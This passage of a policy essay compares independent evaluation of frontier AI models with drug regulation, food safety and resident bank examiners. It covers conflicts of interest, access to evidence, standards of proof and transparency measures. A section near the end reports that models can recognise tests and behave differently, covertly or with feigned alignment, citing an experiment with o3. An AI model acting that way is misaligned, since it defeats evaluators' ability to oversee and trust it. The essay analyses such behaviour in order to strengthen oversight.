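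The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted to ease the restrictions, and his office nominated eight new committee members before the meeting. Six of them had sold peptide products, according to a New York Times report summarised in HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026). The committee backed the first peptide by 8 votes to 6. All six sellers voted in favour, and without them the result would have been 2 to 6. The committee went on to support six of the seven peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026), although the FDA still had to make the decision.

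The health department said that every member had gone through the usual ethics review. The public cannot easily judge how strict that review is. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FDA had not published how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict. The agency withdrew its old guidance in 2019 and had not issued a replacement, though a law had required one for more than 13 years.

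Some members may have sincerely believed that patients would be safer buying from licensed pharmacies than from unregulated websites. Doctors and pharmacists made that argument at the meeting, according to NPR's *Advisers to the FDA back broad access to unapproved peptides* (2026). But the case shows a risk in letting a government choose an AI review panel, because officials who want a particular outcome can pick the members. The open process did help, because journalists could compare the votes with the members' businesses and with the scientists' published objections. Nobody could do that if a private panel gave a developer only a one-line conclusion.

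### Resident bank examiners

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's comparison with banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2008 its on-site teams had direct access to the banks' information and staff, according to the Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review Scope Memorandum* (2008). Some specialists on those teams reported to a separate risk department, so their manager did not need to get along with the bank every day.

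The examiners still did not foresee that year's financial crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, to work with eight of the bank's senior officials to find out what had gone wrong. Their confidential report, which a government inquiry later published, found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, did not look hard enough for problems and did not follow up on them forcefully. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report's finding that examiners often believed "a non-confrontational style" would help them do their jobs.

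*Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, reports no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. Beim instead described a weak form of regulatory capture, in which the regulator does not strictly enforce rules that companies dislike. He attributed it mainly to mid-career examiners' hopes of better-paid jobs at the banks and to examiners' need for bankers to explain what the data mean, since bankers explain more when the relationship is friendly.

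*Senate Hearing 113-570* records that former employees were still complaining about the examination teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs six years after the financial crisis. None of this establishes that working inside the banks made the examiners timid, because nobody compared them with similar examiners who worked elsewhere. Beim thought all bank regulators faced the same problem.

The findings still raise concerns about embedded AI evaluation. The New York Fed's examiners had legal authority and worked for a public body, yet they deferred to the banks. METR depends on developers' permission and has said that its need for good relations with them affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. Beim's preferred remedy, a three-year ban on regulators taking jobs in the industry, would be hard to apply to evaluators because they have few other places to work.

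Unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential under American law, METR can publish its findings and say when it disagrees with a redaction. Outsiders therefore have some chance of noticing if METR becomes too lenient.

### Power to demand evidence

A drug company that withholds important data risks losing approval to sell its drug, so it has a reason to produce evidence before anyone orders it to. In most places, an AI developer can withhold data from an evaluator and still release the model, so missing evidence weakens the evaluator's report more than it harms the developer.

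A bank cannot usually decide which of its risks are important enough for an examiner to see, but Anthropic's terms for METR let the company decide when to share details of its models' architecture. Anthropic normally withholds these details because it fears leaks, though Clubic reports that it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

The law can close part of this gap, as the EU's AI Act does for experts appointed by the Commission. But a legal right to information does not ensure that evaluators will understand it. Beim recalled that in about 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. After he had spent several hours explaining them, the officials still understood swaps only at an elementary level compared with the bankers who traded them. An evaluator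 with a right to every training record might have the same difficulty, and would still want the developer's engineers to help.

Since 2021, EU food law has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority of studies they commission to support an application, so a company cannot run several studies and submit only the best one without the regulator knowing. The same duty would make it harder for an AI developer to shop for a lenient evaluator, but a voluntary version would mainly attract developers with nothing to hide.

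### Standards of proof

NICE publishes a reference case, which sets out its preferred methods for estimating a treatment's costs and benefits. NICE often measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. A company can argue for other methods, but everyone knows which methods it is departing from.

AI developers have no comparable guide for showing that a model is safe. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because METR's earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR and Anthropic could discuss the survey's flaws, but they had no agreed rule for how much evidence would have been enough.

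Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think current practice reaches only the lowest level, and they say the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a legislature required the highest level now, auditors would not know how to provide it.

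Experts in medicine also disagree about evidence. In April 2026 an FDA committee voted 6 to 3 against a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca. The committee had to decide whether delaying the disease's progress was worthwhile in itself. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official, complained to BioSpace that some members had fixated on whether patients lived longer, which the trial was not designed to detect. But members knew what the trial had measured and could argue about its importance, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about whether a test measured the right thing.

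### A changing product

The tablets that patients take after approval have the same active ingredient as those in the trial, but AI developers keep changing their models and safeguards. They often do so without outside approval, so an evaluator may not know that its evidence is out of date. If a product's regulatory approval changes during a NICE appraisal, NICE discusses the effects with the company and the academic group and agrees how to update the evidence, according to its *Developing the guidance*.

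Banks are closer to AI here because their loans and trades change every day, which is one reason to keep examiners on site instead of relying on a yearly visit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with thorough reviews of slowly changing subjects such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

Evaluators have an advantage over drug researchers because they can run thousands of tests on identical copies of a model without risking anyone's health, and can repeat an experiment later if the developer keeps that version. A clinical trial may take years and can never treat exactly the same patient twice. Changes to a model are therefore less of an obstacle to research than to certification, since researchers can still learn from a good experiment on an old version.

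### Experts and time

The New York Fed added 96.5 supervision posts in 2009, an increase of 18.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). This implies that it had about 530 before. Those posts covered many banks, so it is fairer to compare them with METR's entire staff of 35 in August 2026 than with the six at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the bank comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks are examined by teams with rotating staff and procedures tested over decades.

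Hiring more staff would not solve the problem on its own. According to the Federal Reserve's memorandum, the sudden arrival of so many new staff increased the risk of mistakes, because people from the industry needed time to learn to think like supervisors. An evaluator that hired dozens of engineers from AI developers might have the same problem.

Drug regulators can recruit from universities and hospitals, where many experts earn their living without selling drugs. Even so, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting temporary specialists for a cancer committee in May 2025, and an agency insider told BioSpace the result was "absolute chaos". Far fewer people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to.

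Reviewers of AI models also have less time than drug reviewers. The median time from a favourable committee vote to FDA approval is 74 days, and 77 days passed between OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A panel that took that long to review a model would finish at about the time the next one arrived. A drug company can accept the wait because it may sell the drug for a decade or more, but a frontier model can lose its lead within months.

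### Who makes the decision

The FDA's record does not show that purely advisory review would work for AI. The agency follows 88% of its advisory committees' votes, which it could ignore, but it does not sell the drugs. An AI developer that receives a critical review before a launch is in the position of a drug company that can approve its own products, and no one would expect such a company to follow the votes as often.

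The comparison fails most seriously over who receives the advice. At NICE, EFSA and the FDA, outside experts advise a public body that can make the company accept the outcome, while most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers advise the company itself. How binding the advice is therefore matters less in medicine, because even non-binding advice goes to someone other than the seller.

A public decision-maker faces political pressure instead, as the peptide votes showed. It is still easier to correct than a developer, because courts can review an agency's decisions, legislators can question its officials, and voters can replace the government that appointed them. A developer answers mainly to its owners and customers, who may not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

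### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a frontier model can often tell an artificial test from ordinary use, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this can change what it does. In Apollo Research's experiment with OpenAI, o3 took covert actions almost twice as often after researchers removed thoughts about possible testing from its reasoning.

A model can behave more carefully during tests without planning to deceive anyone, because training may have rewarded careful behaviour in situations that resemble tests. The effect is hard to measure because models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. Anthropic says it wants evaluators who understand how a test can fail in this way, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

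Patients and doctors may react to knowing that they are in a drug trial, although the drug itself cannot. Brian Lee, a liver specialist who voted against the first peptide, told the committee that a placebo can convince about 30% of patients that they have improved. Researchers address this by blinding the trial, so that participants don't know who receives the real drug. AI evaluators can do something similar by making tests look like ordinary work, but each new model may be better at spotting the differences. The parallel with food safety is even weaker, because although a company might send the laboratory an unusually pure sample, inspectors can buy the product in a shop instead.

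Banking is the closest comparison. Some banks have made themselves look safer on the dates when they had to report their finances. In 2008 Lehman Brothers used short-term deals to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter, shortly before it collapsed. Examiners who are at a bank all year can compare reporting dates with ordinary days, and embedded evaluators can similarly compare a model's test results with records of its everyday work inside the company. This similarity is probably the best argument for Anthropic's comparison.

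Bankers who hide debts know they are doing it, and their emails or colleagues may expose them. But if an AI model behaves well only when it detects a test, it is possible that nobody at the developer knows. Staff could then honestly answer every question in an interview or on an evaluator's checklist without revealing the problem. The model might also treat everyday monitoring as another test. None of the four fields has a tested method for examining a product that can detect when it is being examined.

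### What could carry over

Some useful practices from these fields don't require legal powers or settled science. Developers and evaluators could separate assessors from reviewers now, as NICE does. For example, SecureBio could test a model for biological risks while a panel that took no part in the work judged the methods. The developer would still make the decision, but it could no longer rely on SecureBio to judge its own tests.

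Declaring interests takes little effort, and FDA rules are a reasonable starting point. Committee members have to report investments, contracts and grants related to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. When the FDA lets someone with a financial conflict take part, it has to publish the nature and size of the interest and its reasons for allowing them to participate at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025 it allowed a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms to take part, and the disclosure gave readers the chance to dispute that decision. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that AI reviewers should also say whether they have ties to one developer or to several.

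Panels could also publish dissent. The FDA's committees report divided votes, and EU law requires EFSA to include minority views in its published opinions. Readers learn much more from an 8 to 6 vote than from a statement that the panel agreed, particularly when the dissenters give their reasons. An AI panel can report that its members disagreed even if it has to keep a working attack secret.

These measures would make failures like the New York Fed's easier to find and debate. They would not have prevented those failures, which came from habits and incentives that no form would have revealed. The table separates these measures from features that need a law and from features that no law can currently provide.

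| Feature | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessor and reviewer | Yes | A contract is enough |
| Published interests of reviewers and witnesses | Yes | It costs little and reveals few secrets |
| Published votes and minority opinions | Yes | Panels can withhold dangerous details |
| Embedded specialists who report to a manager elsewhere | Yes | The evaluator can organise this itself |
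| Right to demand evidence | Only with a law | Developers can otherwise refuse |
| Notice of every evaluation before it starts | Only with a law | Developers with something to hide would not volunteer |
| Reviewers whom the developer cannot choose or dismiss | Only with a law | A developer can leave a voluntary scheme |
| Public decision-maker | Only with a law | The developer otherwise approves its own product |
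| Agreed standard of proof | Not yet | A law can demand proof but cannot invent the methods |
| Product that stays the same after approval | No | Developers keep changing models and safeguards |
| Large pool of independent experts | Not yet | Training them will take years |
| Months for each decision | No, at the current pace of releases | The next model may arrive first |
| Product that cannot recognise a test | No | Frontier models sometimes can |
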